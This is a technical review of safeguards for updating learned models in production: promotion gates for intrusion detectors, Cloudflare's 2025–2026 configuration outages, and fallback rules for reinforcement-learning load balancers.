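| Second release stage | New model for all inputs, old model in shadow mode | 600 labeled results, or a failure |
| Soft hold | Old model | 1,500 inputs, or an emergency |
| Hard hold | Old model | 200 clean inputs in a row, or 5,000 inputs |

RAR retrains only if a detector has reported a change, at least 70% of the labels for the training window have arrived, and the current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount (five percentage points by default). If a detector reports a change but either of the other conditions isn't met, RAR alerts a person, keeps the current model and monitors it more closely. It can still retrain after an alert, once enough labels arrive.

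A filter for corrupted data comes before these conditions. It looks for measurements whose average or variance has moved more than three standard deviations from normal, for too many missing values, and for values that have stopped changing. It also checks the size of the steps between successive readings, because a fault that replaces a slowly moving measurement with random values from its usual range makes the readings jump but hardly changes their average or variance. The filter keeps suspect inputs away from the change detector, though the model must still produce an output for them. The filter can react at once because it needs no labels.

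The two release stages make up a staged release, in which a new version first gets a small share of traffic and gets more only if nothing goes wrong. RAR rolls back to the most recent model that worked in service (the last known good version) if the new model performs worse than the old one by more than a set margin, performs worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives a sustained run of corrupted data.

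Surviving both stages is not enough for promotion. RAR also looks at the second-stage inputs that exactly one of the two models got right. If the new model wins *a* of these and the old one wins *b*, then

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

must be at least 1. With 24 wins against 16, z is 1.26 and RAR promotes the new model. With 22 against 18, it is 0.63 and the old model stays. The bar is low, because a model that is no better would still clear it about 16% of the time.

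After a rollback for poor quality, the soft hold prevents immediate retraining unless accuracy drops sharply. If the rollback was for corrupted data, the hard hold blocks all retraining until the data is clean or the time limit runs out.

Checking a retrained model delays its release. In the experiments, labels arrived 800 inputs late. RAR needs 2,690 inputs after a change to collect enough labels for retraining. The first release stage takes 1,500 inputs plus the 800-input wait for labels, and the second takes 600 plus another 800. Checking therefore takes 3,700 of the 6,390 inputs in the full cycle. If conditions change more often than every 6,390 inputs, each model is already out of date when RAR approves it.

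### What the full framework achieved

Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on 13 data streams, including electricity, weather, airline and insect-sensor data. None was network traffic, so the results only suggest what might happen to an intrusion detector. Each policy scored one point per correct prediction, minus penalties for its retrainings, alerts and rollbacks.

The results partly fit the timing calculation. The researchers compared RAR with a policy that retrained at every alarm and promoted the new model immediately. RAR won by 2,769 points over 355,275 inputs on an insect-sensor stream whose changes were at least 25,497 inputs apart, but lost by 19,094 points over 452,044 inputs on another, where conditions kept changing and returning. One stream that had fit the calculation no longer did when the researchers used a different learning method.

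Overall, the safeguards did more harm than good when retraining carried only a small penalty in the score. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, no policy scored higher on any stream than the better of two simple ones, retraining on a schedule and retraining at every alarm. Removing the staged release from RAR, which also removes rollback, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The release stages had rejected many models that would have helped. RAR beat both simple policies and a model that never changed on only four streams, and only when the penalty for retraining fell within a certain range. On one of these streams, which had a temporary fault followed by a real change, RAR won when one retraining counted as much as 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions. On the other three, the range started at 146 or higher.

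The scoring gives a missed attack the same weight as a false alarm, and the researchers note that unequal weights could change the rankings. Because the score is an average over predictions, it also gives no extra weight to a single disastrous release, such as the automatic update that stopped traffic at Cloudflare in November 2025. Even so, the staged release was not clearly better at preventing large falls in accuracy. Adding it to the policy of retraining at every alarm made the largest fall smaller on only six of the 13 streams.

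RAR avoided unnecessary retraining. On one stream with an artificial change, it retrained twice before the change, while the policy that followed every alarm retrained 17 times. Some of those 17 retrainings may have been justified, because the underlying data was also changing.

The separate holds helped in a test that the researchers designed after their planned test showed no difference. In the new test, a short fault caused a rollback, and a real change followed soon after the data became clean. RAR left its hard hold before the change in all 30 runs, while a version with one fixed waiting period was still locked when the change came in all 30. Accuracy was 67% with the separate holds and 62% with the fixed wait. This shows the mechanism can work, but the researchers had timed the events to trigger it.

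### Keeping the serving model until a challenger wins

A gate can also require a challenger to do well on both old and new data. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) applies this approach to a laboratory loop with the main components of a pressurized-water reactor. A learned model, the champion, uses the past 60 seconds of measurements to forecast 77 temperatures, pressures and flow rates over the next ten seconds. Challengers train in the background. The system tests them on recent measurements and on a replay of the original training data and everything recorded since.

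A retrained model replaces the current one only if it lowers the average error without increasing the size of the worst errors, how often errors cross a warning level, or how often the system has to cut impossible predictions back to physical limits. Language-model agents can recommend retraining or object to a promotion, but the final decision follows fixed rules.

In two experiments unlike the training data, a champion model left unchanged had an average error of 7.06. Updating it under fixed rules alone reduced the error to 6.54, and using a full council of agents to review every step reduced it to 5.72. The evidence for the agents is weak because there were only two experiments with three runs each, and the uncertainty ranges of the updating methods overlapped.

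Lim and colleagues' system can also score a challenger on very fresh data, because the correct answer to every forecast arrives within ten seconds. Intrusion detection lacks this advantage. RAR compares the old and new models on live inputs too, but it has to wait for labels at each stage and doesn't require the new model to do well under earlier conditions.

### When the validation data is wrong

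All these gates depend on the data used for the comparison. Suppose a validation set holds 1,000 connections, and analysts have wrongly labeled 50 of them, from a new botnet, as harmless. The challenger's training data contains the same mistake. Both models classify 930 of the other 950 connections correctly. The old model flags 45 of the botnet's connections, while the challenger has learned to let all 50 through. Measured against the faulty labels, the challenger scores 98% and the old model 93.5%, even though the challenger misses the whole botnet.

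The old model scores 93.5% against the faulty labels and the challenger scores 98%, so the gate approves the challenger. The old model's true accuracy is 97.5%, and the challenger's is 93%. A larger validation set with the same labeling mistake would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong choice.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues did not test this case. In an early experiment, they reversed up to 40% of the gate's labels at random, and the gate still prevented harm. Random errors mostly make the difference between models look smaller. With 40% of labels reversed, a true difference of 30 points shrinks to 6 on average but still favors the better model, whereas a shared mistake favors the worse one. The researchers did not study deliberate poisoning of the training data, alarms or gate, and they do not claim that their gates defend against it.

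They did find a milder form of contamination in their own data. Identical connections had ended up in both the training and test portions, which can inflate the score of a model that has merely memorized them. When they repeated the experiments with all copies of a connection kept in the same portion, the benefit of larger training sets on ToN-IoT fell from 1.00 point to 0.38. They caution that the repeat used new random seeds, so the duplicates may not explain the whole difference.

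RAR's filter detected 99.9% of inputs with obvious corruption, but only 0.5% of those with corruption designed to evade it. The staged release was supposed to catch the damage from corruption that evaded the filter. After the corruption began, RAR rolled back in 22 of 30 runs, yet it scored about 8% lower than the policy that retrained at every alarm. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute this partly to RAR's smaller training sets. The corruption also lasted until the end of the stream, so the test could not show how a model trained on bad data performs once the source is repaired.

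Old validation data causes the opposite mistake, rejecting a useful model. Suppose large nightly uploads used to mean that someone was stealing data, until the company began backing up its files that way. A retrained detector rightly lets the backups through, but such uploads are still labeled as attacks in last month's validation set, so each one it lets through counts as an error. In the replays of recorded traffic, the gate's sample was nine windows old because the challenger had trained on the latest eight. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues suspect that this delay explains why the gates rejected useful challengers after the old detector had collapsed. They ruled out the mix of attacks and harmless connections as the cause. The replay test that Lim and colleagues use could have the same problem whenever the old data contradicts the new.

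On both old and new validation data, the challenger corrupted by the botnet labels scores higher than the old model on the recent data and lower on the older, correctly labeled data. The challenger that has rightly learned about the backups does the same, so no threshold on the two scores can separate these cases. An analyst can, however, look at the connections on which the old and new models disagree. In the botnet example, the models disagree on 45 of the 50 mislabeled connections, and checking even a few of these could expose the mistake.

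## Cloudflare, November 2025: an automatic model update that stopped traffic

On 18 November 2025, a faulty copy of a file used by Cloudflare's bot detector stopped much of the traffic that the company carries. Cloudflare's systems generated a new copy of the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network without allowing time for testing.

Cloudflare has servers in hundreds of cities, which relay traffic between websites and their visitors. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) puts Cloudflare's share of global web traffic at roughly 20%. On each server, a program called the core proxy receives visitors' requests, applies security checks and the website owner's settings, and passes the requests on. One of its modules, Bot Management, uses a learned model to give each request a bot score from 1 (almost certainly from an automated program) to 99 (almost certainly from a person).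 Website owners write their own rules for what to do at each score.

Most of the public evidence about the outage comes from *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), which the company's chief executive published the same day.

### How the file grew too large

The model evaluates a request using a list of traits, called features. Cloudflare keeps this list in the feature file and updates it often because bot operators change their methods quickly.

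To build the file, a program queried a database for the columns of a certain table. The query named the table but not its database, which caused no trouble while the program's account could see only one database with a table of that name. At 11:05 UTC, to make access controls more precise, engineers changed the permissions so that accounts could also see the underlying database where the data is stored. From then on, the query also returned the columns of the underlying table, so the file contained duplicates.

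To save time, the proxy reserves memory for the features in advance, with a limit of 200. The model used about 60. Prince writes that the file doubled in size and that it had more than 200 features, which is hard to reconcile because twice 60 is 120. Either the file already had more rows than the model used, or the query more than tripled the number of rows.

The proxy detected that the file was too large, and its code for reading the file correctly returned an error. The next instruction, `unwrap` in the programming language Rust, takes the result if there is one and crashes if there is an error. The software had no fallback for this error to trigger, so requests that depended on the bot module got an error page.

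### From 11:05 to 17:06

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customers' traffic |
| 11:31–11:35 | An automated test detects a problem, and engineers begin investigating |
| 11:32–13:05 | Engineers concentrate on Workers KV, a storage service that is returning errors |
| 13:05 | They switch Workers KV and the login service Access to an older version of the proxy, which reduces the damage |
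| 13:37 | Confident that the feature file is the trigger, they work on restoring an earlier copy |
| 14:24 | They stop the automatic updates and test the old file successfully |
| 14:30 | They send the old file to the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last affected services are back to normal |

The text of the same report puts the first failures at 11:20 instead of 11:28. With either start time, the main disruption lasted about three hours. The company's later plan for preventing such outages gives the length as "approximately two hours and ten minutes" without explaining the difference.

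The diagnosis took so long partly because the network kept recovering. Engineers were gradually applying the permission change to a cluster of database machines, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a machine that already had the change. If half the machines had it, each new file would have a 50% chance of being bad, and the network would switch between working and failing every ten minutes on average. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from outside, describes how tests of the same service could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

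The engineers suspected an attack because an internal software fault doesn't usually repair itself. Cloudflare had recently faced very large floods of traffic from a network of hijacked devices called Aisuru. Its public status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, also went down. This was a coincidence, but it looked as if someone was attacking both. The errors became steady only when every database machine had the change and every new file was bad.

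A gradual rollout normally limits how many customers a bad change can reach. Here, each file still went to every server, so the rollout limited only how many files were bad. It didn't protect any customers from the fault, and it made the fault harder to recognize.

### What a score of zero did

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. The new version crashed and returned errors. The old version kept running, but it could not calculate bot scores and gave every request a score of zero.

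Zero looks like a harmless placeholder. Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a page of its documentation, defines it as "not computed" and warns that it does not mean a request is safe or human. But a customer's rule compares numbers, and zero is lower than the score of the most obvious bot. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* offers customers several ready-made rules, and they do not all treat a zero the same way:

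| Customer's rule | What happens to a human visitor with a score of zero |
|---|---|
| Block every score below 30, except for known good bots | Blocked |
| Block a score of exactly 1 | Let through |
| Test visitors with scores above 1 and below 30 | Let through without a test |
| No rule about bot scores | Let through |

A copy of *Challenge bad bots* from February 2025, nine months before the outage, recommended the first rule. Prince writes that customers with rules to block bots would have seen large numbers of false positives, meaning real visitors treated as bots. He does not say how many customers this affected.

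A security check that cannot do its job fails open if it lets traffic through and fails closed if it blocks the traffic. The old proxy did both, because it gave all visitors the same score of zero, which let every bot into some websites and blocked every person from others, depending on how the owner had written a rule.

Replacing zero with 99 would have admitted the human visitors on all these sites, but also every bot, including programs that try stolen passwords on login pages. A newspaper might accept this for a few hours, but a bank might not. No number between 1 and 99 is a safe default for both, so a missing score has to be a separate state with an action chosen in advance.

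A default value is a safe fallback only if its consequences are also safe. SmartOverclock could safely default to normal clock speed because its developers knew the processor would then run as it would have without the agent. The developers of Cloudflare's proxy could not know what would follow from a zero, because thousands of customers had written the rules that acted on it.

### A failure of the update path

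The requests during the outage were ordinary, so a detector for distribution shift would have found nothing. The model did not misjudge the requests either. On the new proxy, the program running the model crashed before it produced a score. *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* (2024) describes how Cloudflare continuously evaluates its bot models, but checking a model's accuracy cannot stop the program around it from crashing on a bad file.

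The failure was in how updates reached the model. In its plan of 19 December, Cloudflare (2025) explains that it released software and configuration (the settings and data files that software reads) differently. A new version of the software went first to the company's own employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. If anything looked wrong, the system automatically restored the old version. Configuration went through none of these steps and reached the network within seconds. The feature file was treated as configuration, although a bad one could stop the proxy just as bad software could.

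Loading the file on one server would have been enough to reveal the problem, but Cloudflare skipped this test. It would have been far easier than the promotion gates for intrusion detectors, which need labeled traffic to compare two models.

The servers also had no automatic way to keep the last good file. If the proxy had kept the file it was already using whenever it couldn't read a new one, the alternation between good and bad files would have been nearly harmless, because each server would have skipped the bad ones. Once every new file was bad, the network would have kept running on a slowly aging list of features.

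Instead, engineers had to put the old file back by hand and restart the proxies. This worked within minutes, so most of the three hours went into finding the cause. An automatic fallback would not have needed a diagnosis, because it only has to detect that the new file is unreadable.

A model running on an old file misses the latest adjustments, but here that would probably have done little harm. Cloudflare's plan describes the loss of up-to-the-minute fine-tuning as the worst that should have happened, and according to *Bot scores*, the company used to release its models as fixed versions months or years apart. Unlike SOL's default predictions, which expire within seconds, a feature file a few hours old could still be useful. But the system would have to alert someone that it was rejecting every update, or no one might notice the file getting older.

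Being readable is also a weak test of whether a file is good. If a file had the right 60 features but two were swapped, the proxy would load it without an error, the model would produce wrong scores, and the file would become the last known good version. To catch this, the operator has to watch the scores as well as the error rate.

### A second outage, from a safety switch

On 5 December 2025, before Cloudflare had finished its repairs, another configuration change caused errors on about 28% of the web traffic it serves, for about 25 minutes. No learned model was involved. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off through the global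 configuration system, which sends changes to every server within seconds.

Cloudflare used a kill switch, which quickly disables a rule that causes problems. The switch had worked several times before, but nobody had applied it to a rule that starts another set of rules. The old proxy skipped the rule correctly, then crashed while looking for its results because of a bug that had been there for years. The new proxy did not have the bug, so this time the customers on the old version got the errors.

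The kill switch was a kind of fallback, and it failed in the one situation where it had never been used. Its earlier successes with other rules were no evidence that it would work on this one. The old proxy had done less harm than the new one in November, but this failure, less than three weeks later, showed that older software is not always safer.

### The order of the new safeguards

Cloudflare first stated its remedy in the December outage report. If a configuration file is corrupt or exceeds a limit, the software should log the error and either return to a known good state or pass traffic without a score. Some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. Cloudflare also promised to release configuration as gradually as software, checking the network's health along the way. In its plan two weeks later, the company called gradual release the most important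 part of the work and promised to extend it to all production systems by the end of March 2026.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the programme was complete. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them in stages, watches the network's health and reverses a change that causes trouble. For a feature file like the one in November, there are now three layers of protection:

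1. A staged release should expose the bad file while it affects only a small share of traffic.
2. A server that cannot read the new file should refuse it and keep using the old one.
3. If the old file is unavailable, the server should let traffic through without a bot score.

Cloudflare falls back to the old file before failing open, because the old file preserves most of the protection. The company calls this failing stale. It also reviewed other services one by one to decide whether each should fail open or closed, and banned `unwrap` from nearly all of its production code.

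Cloudflare says that this work would have prevented both outages, but it has published no test in which it sent an oversized file through the new system. The claim is plausible, since a crash produces errors within seconds and a staged release is good at catching such faults. A file that only made the scores worse would be harder to detect, because the error rate would stay normal.

Staging also delays updates that Cloudflare had wanted to deliver quickly. Cloudflare illustrates the new process with Workers, a service that runs customers' programs, where engineers triggered more than 50 releases in a week, often overlapping. A feature file generated every five minutes would mean 2,016 releases a week. In its completion announcement, Cloudflare does not say how long the stages for feature files last or how much later the files now reach the last server.

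Failing open also has drawbacks, which some customers chose to accept in November. ThousandEyes observed website owners redirecting visitors to their own servers from about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. This restored service but gave up the bot protection and the copies of their pages stored near visitors. The social network X switched at about 13:40 and returned the next day. While it bypassed Cloudflare, the network delay rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds for a test computer in Tokyo, and from 4.1 to 8.3 milliseconds for one in Seattle.

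Other customers could not change their settings to get around the failure. Cloudflare's control panel used the company's own tool, Turnstile, to check that people logging in were human, and Turnstile was down. This locked out customers who were not already logged in and had no access token for automated changes. The company says it has since built backup access for 18 key internal services and practiced using it with more than 200 staff.

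### An outage caused by the repairs

On 20 February 2026, halfway through the programme, one of its own changes caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes the effect on customers who bring their own blocks of internet addresses. Cloudflare announces these blocks to other networks so that they can send traffic to the right place. If it withdraws an announcement, the addresses become unreachable.

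Staff had been removing blocks by hand when customers asked. Because manual changes are risky, the programme replaced this work with an automatic task that would regularly find and delete the blocks awaiting deletion. The task's query named the filter `pending_delete` but gave it no value. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every customer's blocks, and the task began deleting them. Like the bot score of zero, the missing value had a default meaning that was dangerous for the step that used it.

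The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that pace, it would have withdrawn the rest in about another two and a half hours. The tests missed the bug because they covered the steps a customer would take but not the task running on its own, and because the test data was not realistic enough.

Recovery was much slower than in November. Many customers could announce their blocks again through the control panel, but about 300 blocks had also lost the records connecting them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to rebuild those records and send them to every machine. Tuber and Trumic give a total duration of 6 hours and 7 minutes, although their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is an hour less.

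In November, the last known good version was a single file that engineers could put back. In February, the same database held both what customers had asked for and what the network was currently doing, so there was no separate working copy to restore. Cloudflare was building a system to keep such copies and restore them quickly, but had not put it into service. It also planned a circuit breaker, a fixed rule that would stop any process from withdrawing too many addresses too quickly, whatever the cause.

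The safeguards were unfinished when the February outage happened, so the outage does not contradict the announcement in May. It shows that installing safeguards requires a series of changes to a running network, and that the early changes are made without the protection of the later safeguards. Smaller incidents continued after the programme ended. Tech Times reports a 20-minute hardware fault in Dallas on 6 June and a problem with security certificates that occurred twice within a week. Neither involved a faulty model update, so they provide little evidence about whether the new safeguards would stop one.

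### From a refreshed file to a retrained model

The model itself now changes more often too. In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* (August 2026), Cloudflare announced that the model behind the bot score retrains continuously on live traffic instead of shipping as a fixed version. A new version could therefore load correctly but make worse decisions than the old one, a risk that was absent in November 2025.

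Cloudflare claims in its press release that its system automatically tests updates against live traffic before they take effect. According to Assodigitale's *Cloudflare lancia Adaptive Intelligence contro i bot alimentati dall'IA* (2026), each candidate first runs in shadow mode beside the current model, and the company holds it back if it produces false positives. Customers' reports of wrongly blocked visitors also become training data. But a model in shadow mode blocks nobody, so customers can't report its mistakes. Cloudflare needs other evidence of which visitors were human, and that evidence is not described in either source.

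Even a better model can cause trouble for a customer whose rule stays the same. If retraining lowers a real visitor's score from 32 to 28, a rule that blocks everything below 30 starts to block that visitor. *Bot scores* therefore advises customers to review their rules periodically, which leaves part of the checking to people who do not know when the model has changed.

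## Load balancing: learning in service while a simple rule guards the queue

Cloudflare can run a new bot model in shadow mode because visitors send the same requests whether or not anyone uses the model's scores. A controller that learns by trial and error can't learn in shadow mode because it has to see what happens after its decisions take effect, so its mistakes affect real users.

*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to limit the damage. Its example is a load balancer, which spreads requests over several servers that hold copies of the same data. Each server has its own queue, where a request can get stuck behind a slow one. If no answer arrives before a timeout, the balancer can send a duplicate request to another server and use whichever answer arrives first. This is called hedging. The learned controller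 chooses a server and a timeout for each request. A shorter timeout helps more stuck requests but gives the servers more work.

### How exploring can overload the servers

Like Pensieve, the controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It gives each possible action a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The load balancer's reward between one decision and the next is the elapsed time multiplied by the number of unfinished requests, with a minus sign, so three requests waiting for 10 milliseconds give a reward of −30.

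The controller has to try actions that look bad, because some may turn out to be good. Engineers can restart a simulator after a mistake, but in a live system the resulting backlog remains. Suppose the servers can finish 1,000 requests a second and 800 arrive. If the controller duplicates 30% of the requests, the servers receive 1,040 copies a second and the backlog grows by 40 every second. Longer queues push more requests past the timeout. Once the controller duplicates every request, the same 800 requests become 1,600 copies a second and the backlog grows by 600 every second.

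This arithmetic assumes that the servers finish every copy, as in Mao and colleagues' simulation. Cancelling the leftover copy would help, but Mao and colleagues note that hedging at high load can still make queues grow without limit.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) describes why a controller may never learn to clear growing queues. Once every job takes longer than the longest timeout, only switching off hedging can drain the queues. Until the controller learns this, the queues keep growing and push it into new states before it can learn what works in the earlier ones. In some of the paper's runs without a fallback, the controller failed to learn at all and the queues grew past tens of thousands of jobs.

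### The handover and its price

The system is in danger when requests arrive faster than the servers can finish them in the long run. Because this is hard to measure directly, Mao and colleagues monitor the longest queue. When any queue reaches 100 requests, the fallback takes over and sends each new request to the shortest queue, without duplicates, until all the queues are empty. In the example above, stopping the duplicates frees capacity for 200 requests a second, so a backlog of 2,400 would clear in 12 seconds.

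Because the rule starts at 100 and stops at zero, control doesn't flip back and forth around a single threshold. Each handover also changes the controller's cost:

cost = elapsed time × (unfinished requests + 500 if the fallback is in charge)

Each millisecond under the fallback rule lowers the controller's score as much as 500 extra unfinished requests would. Without this penalty, the controller would learn to overfill a queue so that the rule takes over. Its early choices are nearly random and worse than the rule's, so this would be the quickest way to improve its score.

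The handovers also determine how much the controller explores. If the fallback has been idle for 500,000 decisions and then starts taking over repeatedly, the workload has probably changed. Each new violation then adds 1 to a setting that makes the controller's choices more random, up to 10. The setting falls by 0.0001 per decision, so it takes 100,000 decisions to fall from 10 to zero. Mao and colleagues set these numbers by hand and doubt that the scheme would work in other applications.

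They also prove that forbidding the unsafe states does not change which policy is best, as long as the best policy never enters them. The proof doesn't apply if the best policy would sometimes let a queue pass 100 during a burst. It also treats the penalty as infinite and doesn't show that the controller will find the best policy.

### Results with three sudden changes

Mao and colleagues simulated ten servers of very different speeds and changed the workload three times without warning. They made small requests more common, then doubled the request rate, then shuffled the servers' speeds. Each time, the controller's old policy soon drove a queue past 100 and the fallback took over. While the controller adapted, the longest queue stayed below 300 and the response time stayed below the target of 100 milliseconds. The appendix qualifies this for early training, when the controller "rarely"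 exceeded the target. A controller without the fallback collapsed within the first 1% of the experiment.

After adapting, the controller cut both the average and the 90th-percentile response time by 9.8% on the first workload and 11.5% on the third, compared with the best fixed heuristic. However, the fixed heuristics used only the shortest and longest timeouts available to the controller, 5 and 50 milliseconds. Timeouts in between might have narrowed the difference.

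The experiments support a limit on how bad performance gets, but not the claim in the paper's introduction that the learned controller never performs worse than the fallback. The rule takes over only at 100 requests, and below that the controller can make poor choices that the rule would have avoided.

### Workloads that change and come back

When the workload changes, this controller overwrites what it learned about the previous one, which is wasteful if the old workload returns every evening. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore keep a separate policy for each kind of workload and add a detector that chooses which policy to use.

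In the simulation, the shortest-queue rule always picks the server. Every half second, the controller only sets the hedging timeout or turns hedging off. The workloads come from one day of recordings at a large web company, and one job in ten takes ten times as long as normal. The detector sorts the workload into one of a few groups by how fast jobs arrive and how large they are. Each new group gets a new policy and one period of exploration. If any queue passes 50 jobs, a safeguard turns hedging off until every queue is below three. This fallback doesn't change the arrivals or the size of the jobs, so the detector can keep working while it is active.

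The researchers tested what each part contributed:

| Part | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Delays during exploration up to ten times the worst seen with it | Delays stay bounded |
| Exploration for each new workload | A controller that explored only once did badly on new workloads | A good policy for each workload |
| Separate policies | A single policy forgot earlier workloads when changes were slow | Earlier policies still worked when their workload returned |
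| Detector built on arrivals and job sizes | A general-purpose change detector did no better than a single policy | 22% better on average than a single policy on a slowly changing recording |

These delays are 95th percentiles. All the methods in the last comparison had the safeguard, so the 22% comes from the detector and the separate policies. The general-purpose detector learns to predict the system's behavior and signals a change when its predictions fail. With its default settings it created hundreds of policies, because real workloads are noisy and often drift without a clear break. The simpler detector could be wrong 10% of the time without hurting performance.

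When the workloads alternated a thousand times faster, a single policy did just as well as separate ones if it also received the arrival rate and job sizes, because it encountered all the workloads during training. Storing old experience and retraining a single policy on it was less reliable. With a small store, the policy forgot old workloads, and a large store contained too little data from any new workload. When the store was split between recent and long-term experience, the policy handled new workloads well but forgot a rare one.

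Exploration is slow, however. One policy needed 728,000 decisions to settle, which takes more than four days at two decisions a second. A workload with a daily cycle would repeat four times before a single policy finished learning, and the researchers had to lengthen their recorded day for the slow-change test.

Some of the same researchers later tried to do without separate policies. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2023) show a smoothly varying workload in which a slightly more sensitive change detector reported 34 changes, none of them meaningful. Their method, LCPO, only checks whether an old situation is far enough from the current one, for example whether two arrival rates differ by more than a set amount. It trains a single policy on the new data while limiting how much the policy's decisions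 may change in those old situations. In a small maze with a trap that came and went, an ordinary learner needed about 2,000 rounds of training to recover the route it had forgotten, while LCPO recovered almost at once. LCPO still needs the safeguard because it still has to explore.

Recent work has strengthened the case for the safeguard. *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts* (2026) tested a simple learner that chooses among settings of Resilience4j, a software library that helps services cope with faults. With a restricted list of safe settings, safe exploration and a limit on the size of the reward, the learner beat the standard settings in every scenario where an improvement was possible. It also beat the best fixed setting when the faults changed over time. Without those precautions, learning was worse than doing nothing. The researchers also acknowledge that their first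 evaluation reported excellent figures while most users' requests were failing, since a system that rejects most requests immediately can have a very short average response time.

### Is the simple rule safer during an update?

The argument for putting a heuristic in charge while a learned model changes rests on four claims, each partly true. The heuristic doesn't depend on the data that may be misleading the model. Engineers inspected it once, and it has not changed since. It takes little compute to run, and it gives the model time to learn.

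The shortest-queue rule still depends on telemetry, though it doesn't learn from it. If a broken server immediately rejects every request, its queue is always the shortest, so the rule sends it nearly all the traffic. Similarly, if the queue lengths are one second out of date and 800 requests arrive each second, all 800 may go to the same server. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) predicts that delayed telemetry will harm learned controllers more than a simple baseline that reads the same data. This is plausible but has not yet been shown. Switching off hedging is more robust because it needs no telemetry.

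Inspecting a rule includes checking its assumptions. The shortest-queue rule can drain the queues only if the servers have enough capacity for the requests. If 1,200 requests a second arrive at servers that can finish 1,000, the backlog grows by 200 a second even under the rule, and somebody has to turn requests away. A rule can also become a poor choice when the workload changes. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) ranked methods of adjusting computing resources by how often they missed their service targets. HPA, a simple autoscaler, came first on constant and periodic workloads but fifth on bursty ones. PPO, a learned method, came second or third on every workload. An operator who expects bursts during an update might be better off with the learned method.

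The computing time the rule saves hardly matters here, because Mao and colleagues' neural network has only 2,689 adjustable numbers. The rule's main drawback is slower service. Its 90th-percentile response times were poor because it never hedges, and it also ignores the speed of the servers. In the simulation, the rule would choose a queue of five requests on the slowest possible server over a queue of ten on the fastest, even though the queue of five takes about three and a half times as long to clear.

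Whether the rule gives the model time to improve depends on how the model learns. If engineers retrain it elsewhere, as with Fugu's six-hour training runs, the rule can run the service until they have trained and checked the new version. SmartHarvest's model even gets better data under its fallback, because it only has to observe how many cores customers use. A controller that learns from the results of its own actions learns much less while the rule is running. Mao and colleagues' training method has to discard all the data collected under the fallback, because the controller didn't choose those actions.

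The argument for falling back to a simple rule is strongest when engineers retrain the model away from the live system and the rule's assumptions still hold. It is weaker when the controller learns in service, because a rule that takes over too often can stop the learning it was meant to protect. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) recommends reporting how often a fallback takes over alongside the results, and warns that having a baseline to run is not in itself a guarantee. Mao and colleagues plot their handovers but don't report the total time spent under the rule.

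### The states the learner never practices

A more serious objection is that the controller may become very good at managing short queues but never learn to handle a queue of 150, because it loses control when a queue reaches 100 and gets it back when the queues are empty. If the fallback later fails, or engineers remove it because it has rarely been needed, the controller will face long queues with no useful experience of them.

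One answer is that it doesn't need any. The penalty trains the controller to avoid long queues, and the rule handles those that still occur. This is a reasonable design, but it makes the rule a permanent part of the system. Mao and colleagues compare their fallback to a child's training wheels, which is misleading here because a child eventually rides without them. The controller can also incur the penalty for long queues it didn't cause. If the number of requests suddenly doubles, a queue may pass 100 whatever the controller does.

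Another answer is to let the controller practice a little further out as it improves. Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, studied learned controllers for simulated wireless and multi-hop networks. They first run an established rule alone to find the backlog above which it reliably shrinks the queues. The learned controller then handles anything below this threshold. On one network with four users, the estimate was 22 packets after smoothing and 44 without it, so noisy data would have given the controller twice as much room as intended. After each training period, the threshold can move:

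new threshold = old threshold + γ × (1 − *R*)

*R* is the share of time that the rule was in charge, and γ sets the size of the step. If the rule was needed 10% of the time, the threshold rises by 0.9γ, but if it was needed 80% of the time, the threshold rises by only 0.2γ. But when the rule is hardly needed, the threshold does not change, because the controller is no longer getting practice near it. Wigmore and colleagues warn against simply raising the threshold on a schedule, because the controller could let the queues grow as fast as the threshold, bringing back the runaway backlog. They prove that the queues remain bounded for any finite threshold, but the bound can be far above what users will tolerate.

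It would be more efficient to learn from what the rule does. Wigmore and colleagues do this in part, by training a second network on all the data, including the periods under the rule, to estimate how bad each state is. The controller itself learns only from its own decisions, so it can learn that a backlog of 60 is bad but not what to do about one. Mao and colleagues suggest reweighting the rule's data to correct for the difference between its actions and the controller's. This can't fill the whole gap, because the shortest-queue rule never sends a duplicate, so its data contain no examples of hedging in a long queue.

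Hamadanian and colleagues found a neater solution for video streaming. At first, their controller chooses the quality only when the player has plenty of video in its buffer, and the buffer rule handles the rest. To train the controller on a nearly empty buffer, the system underreports how much video is ready. It might report six seconds when there are 20, then track what would have happened from there. The controller learns from these simulated stalls while the viewer's video keeps playing. Early training without any safeguard had stalled playback for as long as the video itself. The safeguard made the stalls far shorter, and the controller ended up just as good.

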